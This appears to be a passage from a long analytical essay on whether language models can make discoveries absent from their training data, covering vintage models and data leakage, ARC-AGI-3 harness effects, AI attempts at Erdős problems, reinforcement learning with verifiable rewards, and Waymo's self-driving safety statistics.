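Talkie's training data contained some text from after the cutoff date. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws, and the 13-billion-parameter version has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can come from misdated modern documents, or from modern introductions and footnotes in old books. Levine and colleagues used a program to filter out documents containing anachronisms, but it missed some.

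A second source of leakage is the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Levine and colleagues took their first set of instructions and answers from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar old works. They then used Claude, a modern model, to rate talkie's answers and to hold conversations with it for further training. They acknowledge that this influenced talkie's behaviour. After the process, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in listicles.

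Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried to be stricter in *A Language Model from 1913*. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of text dated between 1700 and 1913. When they trained it to answer questions, they required each answer to use only words from a historical source passage and a short list of function words such as "the".

They then tested their own model and several others on historical events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025. They described each event, asked for the year and an explanation, and had another language model judge the answers. In the table, an answer counts as recall if it contained at least some correct information that was not in the question. The science scores for the first three models are from the versions without chat training.

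| Model | Cutoff | Easier school science questions answered correctly | Events before the cutoff recalled | Events after the cutoff recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 55.8% | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 43.3% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 36.7% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 30.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

A good score in the last column is evidence against leaks only if the model can recall what it was trained on. TimeCapsuleLLM recalled no later events but also hardly any earlier ones, so its score is not evidence that its training text is free of leaks. TypewriterLM recalled about a fifth of the earlier events. If it recalls leaked events equally well, about 3% of the later events appear somewhere in its training text. The real share may be higher, because leaked events probably appear in fewer documents, or lower, because a vague answer can be right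 by luck.

Luo and colleagues traced two of the leaks. They had filtered documents by date, but the recorded date for a journal or other series could be the year the series began. Their collection therefore included a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States* that mentions the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918, because the series began in 1882. An early version of the model had information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, apparently from the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789.

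Dating every volume of a journal by its first is an especially serious mistake in a test on relativity, because physicists publish in long-running journals. The Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* began in 1665, and in 1920 it published the eclipse measurements that supported Einstein's theory of gravity. A filter that made this mistake would let that paper into a collection of seventeenth-century text. Models seem to need to see an ordinary fact many times to memorise it, so one paper may be too little, but it could still make a model more likely to produce the right idea.

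Outsiders can look for such mistakes only if they have the training text. Luo and colleagues released theirs. When talkie came out, Willison (2026) wrote in a blog post, also called *Introducing talkie*, that its base model's training data were entirely out of copyright and that he hoped the team would later release them.

### Why vintage models are weak

These models are far from being physicists, as their scores on the school science questions in the table show. A model that gets 56% of the easier questions right should not be expected to come up with general relativity. Most of the questions offer four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 with about an eighth as many parameters as talkie, scored 50.8%, and Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scored 77.4%.

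GPT-1900 is a 3.29-billion-parameter model from Michael Hla's project Machina Mirabilis. Its cutoff comes before both of Einstein's theories of relativity, which makes it attractive for an Einstein Test. But Luo and colleagues point out that it learned to follow instructions from answers written freely by modern language models. If it says something that sounds like relativity, the idea could have come from those answers. Its score of 36.7% on the science questions also makes it hard to tell whether such a statement reflects insight or luck.

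Poor transcription is part of the problem. All the text in talkie's training set originally existed on paper, so software had to convert images of pages into text. In controlled experiments by Levine and colleagues, a model trained on conventional software's transcriptions performed only 30% as well as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts with equal computation. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription software makes fewer errors, but it sometimes inserts modern facts into old documents, which would defeat the purpose of training only on old text.

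Modern tests also put vintage models at a disadvantage. Luo and colleagues had Claude rewrite multiple-choice questions about everyday activities, such as cooking and fishing, in the style of the 1800s. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from about 66% to 54%, while TypewriterLM's rose from 36% to 40%. In *Chronologic* (2026), Underwood, Qiu and colleagues tested talkie and its modern twin on questions based on texts published between 1831 and 1930, scoring a model as correct when it gave the right answer the highest probability. On questions of knowledge and inference, talkie got 44% right and the twin 34%. Each twin therefore did better on the kind of text it was trained on, as expected under distribution shift.

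### Did Einstein have enough data?

Larson argues that induction cannot supply new hypotheses and that scientists need abduction to form them. In *LLMs can’t jump* (2026), Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a more specific version of this argument, using general relativity.

Zahavy points out that Newton's theory of gravity had very few errors to correct. Experiments had shown to about one part in a billion that gravity accelerates all materials equally. The one known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, which turns about 43 seconds of arc (0.012 degrees) per century faster than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers suspected that an undiscovered planet, which they named Vulcan, was the cause. The best-known confirmation of Einstein's theory, the bending of starlight by the Sun, came only after he had published it.

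Training reduces errors, so training a system to predict the measurements then available would have done almost nothing to move it away from Newton's theory. The system might have added a planet to its model, as astronomers did. Zahavy infers that the assumptions behind general relativity cannot have come from induction. They cannot have come from deduction either, because deduction starts from assumptions.

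Zahavy thinks Einstein arrived at the equivalence principle, the idea that acceleration and gravity are the same phenomenon, by imagining a physical experience. Einstein pictured a physicist in a closed box that is accelerating through empty space. When the physicist lets go of two objects, the floor reaches both at once, so they seem to fall at the same rate whatever they are made of. Nobody inside the box could tell acceleration from gravity. Zahavy argues that Einstein relied on the feeling of weight and falling, which a language model lacks, and that an AI system would need a simulated world in which it could act.

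The history of special relativity also supports part of his argument. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs that the Earth was moving through the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light, and found none. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether by proposing that objects moving through it become shorter, which would hide the effect of the Earth's motion. Einstein explained the result without the ether. Both explanations fitted the experiment, so repeating it a thousand times would not have shown which was right.

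### Looking for a theory after training

Zahavy's point about errors is convincing for a system that can only fit measurements, but a language model does not have to find a theory during training. It could learn from old text how scientists proposed and checked explanations, then use that ability to write thousands of candidate theories and discard those that conflict with known results. The model would be applying a learned procedure to a new case, as with the slope calculations that Ruis and colleagues studied, though devising a theory of gravity is much harder.

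Such a search could look for contradictions between theories, so it would not need large errors in Newton's predictions. Under special relativity, no signal can travel faster than light, but in Newton's theory gravity acts instantly at any distance. Zahavy accepts that an AI system could find such contradictions in the scientific literature, and that a language model given the assumptions Einstein had in 1915 could plausibly derive general relativity. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he also grants that language models can do ordinary abduction, such as choosing the disease that best explains a patient's symptoms. But he denies that they can invent an explanation for which the language has no model yet.

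Besides the errors, the evidence included a coincidence in Newton's theory. In that theory, an object has one mass that determines how hard it is to move and another that determines how strongly gravity pulls it. Nothing in the theory requires the two to be equal, but experiments had found them equal to one part in a billion. This should matter to a learner that favours short descriptions, because recording a ratio to that precision takes about 30 bits. But adding a rule to Newton's theory that the two masses are equal saves nearly all of those bits. Einstein's theory explains the rule but requires much harder mathematics, so a preference for short descriptions doesn't clearly favour it. Zahavy similarly argues that the search for general relativity made physics more complicated before making it simpler.

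Zahavy's claim about the body is weaker. Einstein used physical intuition, but that doesn't show that nobody could reach the equivalence principle without it. Old books contain many descriptions of falling, and nearly everyone who has felt weight failed to think of the principle. Zahavy's remedy is also untested. The video models that Kang and colleagues trained could not correctly predict the motion of a ball at an unfamiliar speed, although Zahavy could reply that those models learned from video without acting.

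Leslie, commenting on Zahavy's paper, suggests that great scientists' convictions work like search heuristics, pushing them towards explanations that the data do not reveal. Michael Faraday, for example, expected apparently separate forces to be connected because he believed that God had created an orderly world. A model might acquire such an inductive bias by training on the writings of physicists who had it. A system trained entirely by induction could then propose hypotheses that no measurement suggested.

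Larson and Zahavy are probably right that fitting measurements would not have produced general relativity, but nobody has shown whether a model trained on text could produce such a theory. Current models have produced new mathematics, but mathematicians can usually state the problem in existing concepts and check the proof, while Einstein had to choose both the problem and new assumptions about the world.

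Hassabis's test would not settle this disagreement, because its 1911 cutoff is too late. Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907, so the training data would include the idea that Zahavy says a language model couldn't have produced. The model would still have to find other assumptions, such as the idea that falling objects follow the straightest possible paths through curved spacetime, but a fair test of Zahavy's claim needs a cutoff before 1907.

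### What a pass or a failure would show

If talkie failed to discover general relativity, we would learn almost nothing about induction from that failure alone. Researchers could make it more informative by giving the same task to a model of the same size trained on modern text that covers relativity. If that model can't produce a coherent derivation even with the answer in its training data, the task is too hard for models of that size, and we can't infer from talkie's failure whether it lacked the necessary data.

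Making vintage models much larger will be difficult because the supply of historical text is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens of it, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 times that much. A cutoff before 1907 would leave even less text.

Einstein and many of the physicists he was answering published in German, while talkie and TypewriterLM learned almost entirely from English. A model trained only on English text would lack some of the arguments that led to relativity, so its failure could be due to missing data rather than the way it learns. Levine and colleagues say that adding other languages is a high priority.

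A pass would be much more informative if the researchers had ruled out leaks and kept hints to a minimum. Even the choice of question gives the model a hint. In 1906 physics had many open problems, and few people thought gravity was among the most urgent. If researchers ask the model to reconcile gravity with special relativity, they have already made one of Einstein's most important choices for it. They could ask the question in several versions, from "What is wrong with current physics?" to a description of the man in the box, and report how often the model succeeds with each.

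Hindsight can distort the scoring too. Suppose a model writes 1,000 conjectures, including one that gravity resembles acceleration. A judge who knows Einstein's theory may call that one a discovery and ignore hundreds about the ether, even though the model didn't mark any of them as more likely to be true. Researchers could limit the model to a few answers and mix these with conjectures that physicists published at the time, including wrong ones. Judges would then score them all without knowing which came from the model.

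Asking for numbers would be better still. General relativity accounts for Mercury's extra 43 seconds of arc per century, but astronomers already knew that figure, so a model could adjust a wrong theory to fit it. The theory also predicts that starlight passing the edge of the Sun bends by about 1.75 seconds of arc, roughly twice what Einstein had calculated in 1911. No one had measured this bending before the cutoff. If a model derived the correct value from its own assumptions, neither copying nor generous grading could easily explain the result.

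General relativity is still a poor choice for a first test, because almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed it. Smaller advances would give more useful results. Levine and colleagues mention Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent for xerography, the process behind photocopiers. Researchers could collect several hundred such cases and measure whether a model gives the real solution a higher probability than plausible alternatives that failed. They could then train models of the same size on a tenth, a third and all of the available text, and see whether more text helps with discoveries that none of it contains.

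## Unfamiliar tests and new mathematics by frontier models

Vintage models are too small to show what the largest current models can do. Researchers can test the largest models on tasks written after their training ended, so a model that solves one can't have copied the solution.

A model that has never seen a test's puzzles may still have practiced on similar ones. Suppose an examiner writes 100 secret puzzles in a format that everyone knows. A developer can generate a million other puzzles in that format and train a model on them. The secret puzzles are then new draws from a familiar training distribution, and solving them shows little more than a good score on ordinary held-out examples would. Such practice is harder to detect than contamination, because searching the training data for the secret puzzles finds nothing.

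### Puzzles and games without instructions

The ARC Prize foundation runs the ARC-AGI tests, which grew out of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. In an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and then applies it to a new grid. When the test launched in March 2025, at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts, while the best AI systems scored below 10%. By February 2026, ARC Prize had verified a score of 84.6% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think.

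ARC Prize suspected that some of the progress came from training on ARC material, though it didn't know how much. Its review of the 2025 competition described a prompt that contained only grids of digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Gemini 3 Deep Think still referred to the digits by the colours ARC assigns them in its reasoning. ARC Prize concluded that the model's training data included a good deal of ARC material.

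ARC-AGI-3, which launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the controls, rules and goal by playing. In one game, the controls lengthen, shorten and rotate mechanisms on the screen. Another is a maze with guards and moving patrols. People can solve all the games. About 500 members of the public tried them, and a player's score depends partly on how few actions it needs compared with theirs.

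The best score for a leading model at launch was 0.5%, and in July Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, which is the program that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its scores on both:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
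| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Between moves, the Standard harness preserves only the notes Astra chooses to write. The Provider Adapter instead keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations so the model can keep using them. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to none, so keeping a record of the game probably mattered more than thinking longer about each move.

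Both columns come from the same trained model, so the 36-point gap at maximum effort cannot be due to training data. The gap also makes it easy to compare models incorrectly. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, although the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

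That article's headline is an overstatement, however. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described giving Sol similar help. Tripling 7.8% gives about 23%, far below what Astra achieved with either harness. Most of the difference between the two models' scores must therefore come from the models themselves.

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This counts against a simple version of the frequency constraint, because the rules of a new game may never have occurred in the training data, and Astra worked them out from a small number of its own moves. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people, even when they succeeded.

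Still, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence. Some of the games are also public, so developers can build imitations of them. In its account of the result, ARC Prize does not mention checking whether developers had done this.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Unsolved mathematical problems are better protected against copying because they have no published solution. But announcements of AI solutions are weak evidence of a model's general ability. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) cites the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not." Companies also tend not to disclose how much an attempt cost or how much mathematicians helped.

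The test fixes the problems, the budget and the method in advance. Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues the problems of Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician who posed more than a thousand of them. Of the 652 still open in August 2026, Bloom picked the ones he considered most interesting and difficult, and these became 68 conjectures. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt at each, with $300 of computation and 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it has a copy of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

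Astra resolved two of the 68 problems in the official run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 resolved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets, and it resolved three more. All the attempts together cost over $220,000. Astra resolved one problem in all six attempts at it, using what seem to be three different arguments, so luck does not explain that result. But 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems resolved none of them.

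One of the three extra results concerns the first entry in Bloom's catalogue, a 1931 problem about sets of whole numbers in which no two selections have the same total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is slightly smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as one likes if n is large enough.

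No model could have found that proof in its training data, though the parts may have been there. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that even a famous problem may need only a small change to a known method. Experts can take a long time to decide how much of a proof is new. Scientific American reported that two of the most exciting results in a set OpenAI published in August used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. That is a fair complaint about credit and about OpenAI's description of the work, but it doesn't make the results copies, since mathematicians combine existing ideas too.

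### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the families, which would be about 6% of the problems posed, and special cases for another 27%. The average result took computation equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. That leaves less room for human guidance than in earlier announcements, though OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results.

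Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one also invalidated the other two, and it revised 14 more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He considered seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Checking has been slow, and by late November only about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some of the unformalised proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

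A Lean proof establishes only the statement written in Lean, which may differ from the original problem. In Adamczewski and Bloom's test, a model has to prove the exact statement the testers wrote. OpenAI supplied its own statements, and Leech and colleagues noted four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed that they matched the original problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes how this can go wrong. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

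The same problem shows that ideas for solving an open problem may already be in a model's data. Two mathematicians working on Navier–Stokes, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. Unpublished notes can reveal much of a solution, and outsiders can't check whether a company's model had access to them.

The most useful independent evidence comes from Bloom's 68 conjectures, because he chose them before any of these results. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 as solved as of 29 October, many of them by OpenAI's October release. The solutions came from different systems with different budgets, so they do not count as a score of 25%. But none of these problems had a known solution three months earlier, and it is very hard to see how a system that only repeats its training data could have solved so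 many. The published proofs may now enter training data, so Epoch AI plans to compare later models only on problems that were still open at those models' cutoff dates.

### Worlds with different physics

New mathematics still follows the usual rules. Models seem to have more trouble with unfamiliar problems when the right answer conflicts with patterns repeated in the training data.

In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) tested this by inventing laws of physics. In one world, force is proportional to speed instead of acceleration, so a pushed block moves at full speed immediately and stops as soon as the push ends. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro read 12 observations from this world in everyday language. They then had to propose rules for it, restate them precisely, use them to make numerical predictions and check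 their own work for mistakes. Each model made five attempts.

Only six of the 15 attempts passed, but that understates how well the models did, since their predictions were right in 14. GPT-5.5 failed three times, only because the judges found its correct rules repetitive or badly organised. Gemini did worst. Zhang reports that in four of its five attempts it reverted to the ordinary law instead of inferring the new one.

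The models also passed six of 15 attempts in a world based on Aristotle's physics, which they would have read about mainly as a mistaken theory. They passed none in Decay World, where every directly measurable quantity loses 1% of its value per second. They nearly always predicted the right direction of change there, but often got the amount wrong because they went back to standard formulas. To take an invented example, if a pendulum's length shrinks by 1%, the time of its swing falls by about 0.5% in ordinary physics, but by 1% in Decay World, because the time is itself directly measurable.

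Such errors seem to come from the frequency constraint, since a relationship that occurs in thousands of textbooks overrides one that occurs only in the prompt. But an attempt fails if even one prediction is wrong, so zero out of 15 is weaker evidence against the models than it sounds. A model that got each of six predictions right 70% of the time would get all six right in only 12% of attempts, and would have about a 15% chance of failing all 15. The models Zhang tested are also older than Astra, and one of them, GPT-5.5, resolved none of Bloom's conjectures. Running the same test on newer models would show whether they are less prone to fall back on familiar physics.

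The games in ARC-AGI-3 are unfamiliar too, but a player who knows nothing about guards or rotating arms has no strong habit to overcome. This may partly explain why Astra did so well on them, although nobody has tested the same model on both kinds of task.

### Before and after the cutoff

Another way to test models on unfamiliar material is to compare their performance on work published before and after their training data ends. *InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) turned 30 neuroscience papers into a kind of game. Given a paper's general topic, the model proposes a question and designs a study to answer it. The program finds the closest study in the paper and reveals its result. The model eventually writes its conclusions, and another model compares them with the paper's.

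Four of the five models, all except DeepSeek-R1, did worse on papers published after their cutoff dates. Cui takes the drop as a sign that the models rely on familiar knowledge and have trouble with new science.

That is plausible, but papers from after the cutoff may also be harder, or may build on other recent findings missing from the model's training data. In the second case, the model lacks facts and may reason perfectly well. With only 30 papers, a few difficult ones could produce a drop. Not many of them can have appeared after Claude 4.5 Sonnet's cutoff, which Cui gives as September 2025. A better comparison would test two similar models on the same papers, one trained before the later papers appeared and one trained after. If both did worse on the later papers, difficulty would explain the drop.

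All five models are from 2025, and the best had a conclusion score of only about 0.3 out of 1. Cui accepts that the study can't yet distinguish a limit on generalisation from missing facts or contamination.

### How a checker turns attempts into data

Astra is far better at mathematics than the models of two years earlier, probably in part because of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a kind of training that doesn't need people to write more mathematics. This training takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and gives it problems whose answers a program can check.

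The model writes, say, 16 solutions to a problem, each with its full working. The program marks each one right (1) or wrong (0). Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful solutions more likely and the unsuccessful ones less likely. A common method compares each solution's score with the group's average, which is 1/16 if only one solution is right. That solution is well above the average, so training strongly reinforces it, while each failure is slightly below and becomes slightly less likely. Next time, perhaps three of the 16 will be right. The developer repeats this with many thousands of problems.

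The solutions are self-generated data, and the checker supplies the information that the unchecked text in the section on learning curves lacked. The checker also changes how often things occur in the model's training data. A method that appears in one of 16 attempts, and perhaps almost never in human writing, can soon make up most of the successful examples. Because the model partly sets these frequencies, the frequency constraint no longer depends only on what people wrote.

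But the model has to succeed sometimes to learn. With a success rate of one in 16, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 16 attempts is right. With a rate of one in a million, all 16 will almost certainly fail. Every attempt's score will then equal the group's average, and the model will learn nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need to choose problems the model can sometimes solve, give partial credit, or start with easier versions.

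The checker also has to be very accurate. If a model proves a theorem in 1% of its attempts and the checker accepts 2% of wrong proofs, then out of every 100 attempts the checker accepts about one correct proof and two wrong ones. About two thirds of what the model learns to imitate is then wrong. The model may even get better at writing the kinds of wrong proof that the checker accepts. Lean accepts almost no wrong proofs of the statement it is given, while a program's tests catch many errors but not all. No program can reliably judge whether a historical essay is right or a joke is funny.

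People can do the judging instead, but not nearly often enough. In June 2025, Tao said of proofs at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, that "you can't hire enough humans to grade those". The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that, a month later, an OpenAI model solved five of the contest's six problems with proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI said it used general-purpose reinforcement learning and did not train the model specifically for the contest. It did not explain how it graded the proofs during training, so it is unclear how far the method extends beyond answers a program can check.

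### New abilities or better aim

Yang Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning mostly makes models better at finding successful lines of reasoning they could already produce. They compared models before and after this training, giving each model up to hundreds of attempts at every problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt was right. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the original models solved more when given many. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had narrowed the range of reasoning the models would try.

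An example shows how both results can be true. Suppose the original model solves problem A in 60% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. Training raises the success rate on A to 99% and lowers the rate on B to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 31% to about 50%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model is almost certain to solve both, while the trained one can solve only A.

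Other researchers questioned whether a correct final answer was enough to count an attempt as a success. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which both sides used, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Xumeng Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct. By that measure, they found that reinforcement learning helped even when models had many attempts. Yue and colleagues had checked some of the reasoning by hand and found valid solutions from the original models, so guessing can't explain their whole result.

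Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia argued instead that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. They trained a small model for much longer on more varied tasks, and reported that it solved some tasks that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had. In another 2025 experiment, Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model a set of invented operations on strings of letters. Reinforcement learning on problems that combined two operations then helped the model with problems that combined more than two. Training it on correct worked examples of the same combinations didn't. Both results suggest that training can give a model new abilities, at least by combining skills it already has.

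The dispute depends partly on how many attempts are allowed. A language model gives nearly every string of text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write every proof. If a solution has one chance in 10³⁰ of appearing, saying that the model could already produce it is true but useless. Training that raises the chance to one in ten gives people an ability they didn't have before. Yue and colleagues' finding is more interesting because a few hundred attempts are practical, and it shows that the models they tested could already produce much of what looked like new reasoning. Those models were much smaller than Astra and their training was much shorter, so the result may not apply to Astra.

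### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go programs, and Richard Sutton made the broader case for self-generated data in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argued that useful human data is running out in fields such as mathematics and programming, and that imitating people can't take a system far beyond what people know. They concluded that future systems should learn mostly by acting and observing the results over long periods. Their rewards should come from measurements of the world, such as a patient's heart rate or a crop's yield, instead of a person's opinion of their answers.

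Their best example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more by trying to prove statements and checking the results. The system therefore produced about a thousand times as many examples as people had given it.

Lean can check a proof in seconds or minutes, though, and a failed proof harms nobody. A crop takes a season, a treatment may take years to show its effect, and a wrong experiment on a patient can't be undone. Silver and Sutton are probably right that experience can supply information no existing text contains, since much of it would be interventional data. But where each result is slow or expensive to get, there will be far fewer attempts than in mathematics, and the long tail becomes a problem again.

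### What produced the gains

The results in mathematics and ARC-AGI-3 refute the claim that language models can only return what people have written. Larson told an interviewer that the inferences have to be in the data, and in one sense they still are, because the training text contains the axioms and known methods that a proof uses. But every theorem follows from axioms, so on this reading his claim no longer rules out anything that people doubted machines could do. The results also count against his view that learning from data would fall short of hard reasoning however fast computers became.

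They bear less on his view that machines can't invent hypotheses. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their test measures whether a model can solve problems, not whether it can find good ones, which is often the harder part of research. There is a hint that models may be starting to find problems too. Infobae reports that several mathematicians told Scientific American that some questions in OpenAI's October release were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that the model may have posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this.

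The results also don't show that more data was responsible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of work on training from text, reinforcement learning and alignment (getting a model to do what people intend), but doesn't separate their effects. On ARC-AGI-3, a better way of keeping track of the game added 36 points with no further training. On Bloom's conjectures, larger budgets and repeated attempts raised the number of solutions from two to five with the same model.

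Human text still mattered, because reinforcement learning can't begin until the model gets something right. A model that had never read any mathematics would fail all 16 attempts at every problem, so there would be no correct answers to reinforce. Astra's first successes on hard problems may have depended on a larger or better collection of human text than earlier models had. If so, more data made the later gains possible without directly producing them. OpenAI could test this by giving the same reinforcement learning to two models of equal size, one trained on a tenth as much text as the other, but it has not published such a comparison.

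## Self-driving cars as a field test of rare events

A self-driving car can't learn to avoid fatal crashes by trial and error, the way a program can learn to write proofs, because its errors would kill people. In a passage quoted in Mind Matters' *Automated Driving and Other Failures of AI* (2021), Larson used driving as an example of where machine learning breaks down. He wrote that advances in recognising objects look good until, "somewhere out on the long tail of unanticipated consequences", a car rams a passenger bus while taking care to miss a pylon, and he added that this had happened. In his view, a car maker can record an enormous amount of driving and still have no example of the rare case that matters.

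The Mind Matters review made the stronger claim that full automation, meaning a car that needs no human guidance anywhere, seemed to be getting further out of reach even as machine learning improved. A column in Communications of the ACM made a similar point after a driverless car got stuck in concrete: "No matter how much data these things are trained on, there's always something new."

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, now runs driverless taxis. By May 2026 it was operating in ten major US cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). Larson's passage can be read as two predictions, and there is now evidence on both. The first is that rare cases would keep cars from driving safely without a human driver. The second, weaker prediction is that unfamiliar situations would keep causing failures however much the cars had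 driven.

### How many miles it takes

Most driving is easy, and the harm comes from a tiny share of it. A common figure for US roads is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or one death for every 92 million miles. Suppose a program drives perfectly except in one situation, which comes up once in 10 million miles and always kills someone. Its average performance would look superb, but it would be about nine times as deadly as human drivers.

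Suppose self-driving cars have covered n miles without a death. If the true rate were p deaths per mile, the probability of this would be about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. The cars must therefore drive about 3/p miles without a death to rule out a rate of p or higher with 95% confidence. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates that for a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, this distance is 275 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports the same distance. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover it.

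That is the best case. If one person dies along the way, the distance rises to about 435 million miles. If the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, showing this takes roughly five billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't demonstrate safety before the cars go on sale.

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, almost exactly the RAND distance. But at the national rate, that distance would produce only about three deaths, and Waymo says its mileage is still too small to judge deaths separately. It has instead reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The simulation is useful, but people had caused every crash in it, so it can't reveal a kind of crash that only a computer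 would have.

The calculation also assumes that the driver stays the same. At Waymo's recent rate of over 4 million miles a week, 275 million miles would take well over a year, and the company updates its software much more often. Miles driven with an old version are only indirect evidence about a new one, and one of Waymo's updates introduced a serious fault.

### Whether more driving data helps

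In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) at Waymo tested the effect of scale using 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles. They trained 84 models. Each receives five seconds of history (the shape of the road, the state of the traffic lights, and the position, size and speed of everything nearby) and predicts the next 11 seconds. The error fell steadily as the researchers increased computation, enlarging the models and the dataset together.

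For a given amount of computation, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed much more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is partly because most recorded driving is uneventful, so a model needs a lot of it to learn the less common manoeuvres. On the streets where Waymo operates, human-driven vehicles are in only about 0.21 crashes with a serious injury per million miles, so 5.6 million miles of ordinary driving would contain about one.

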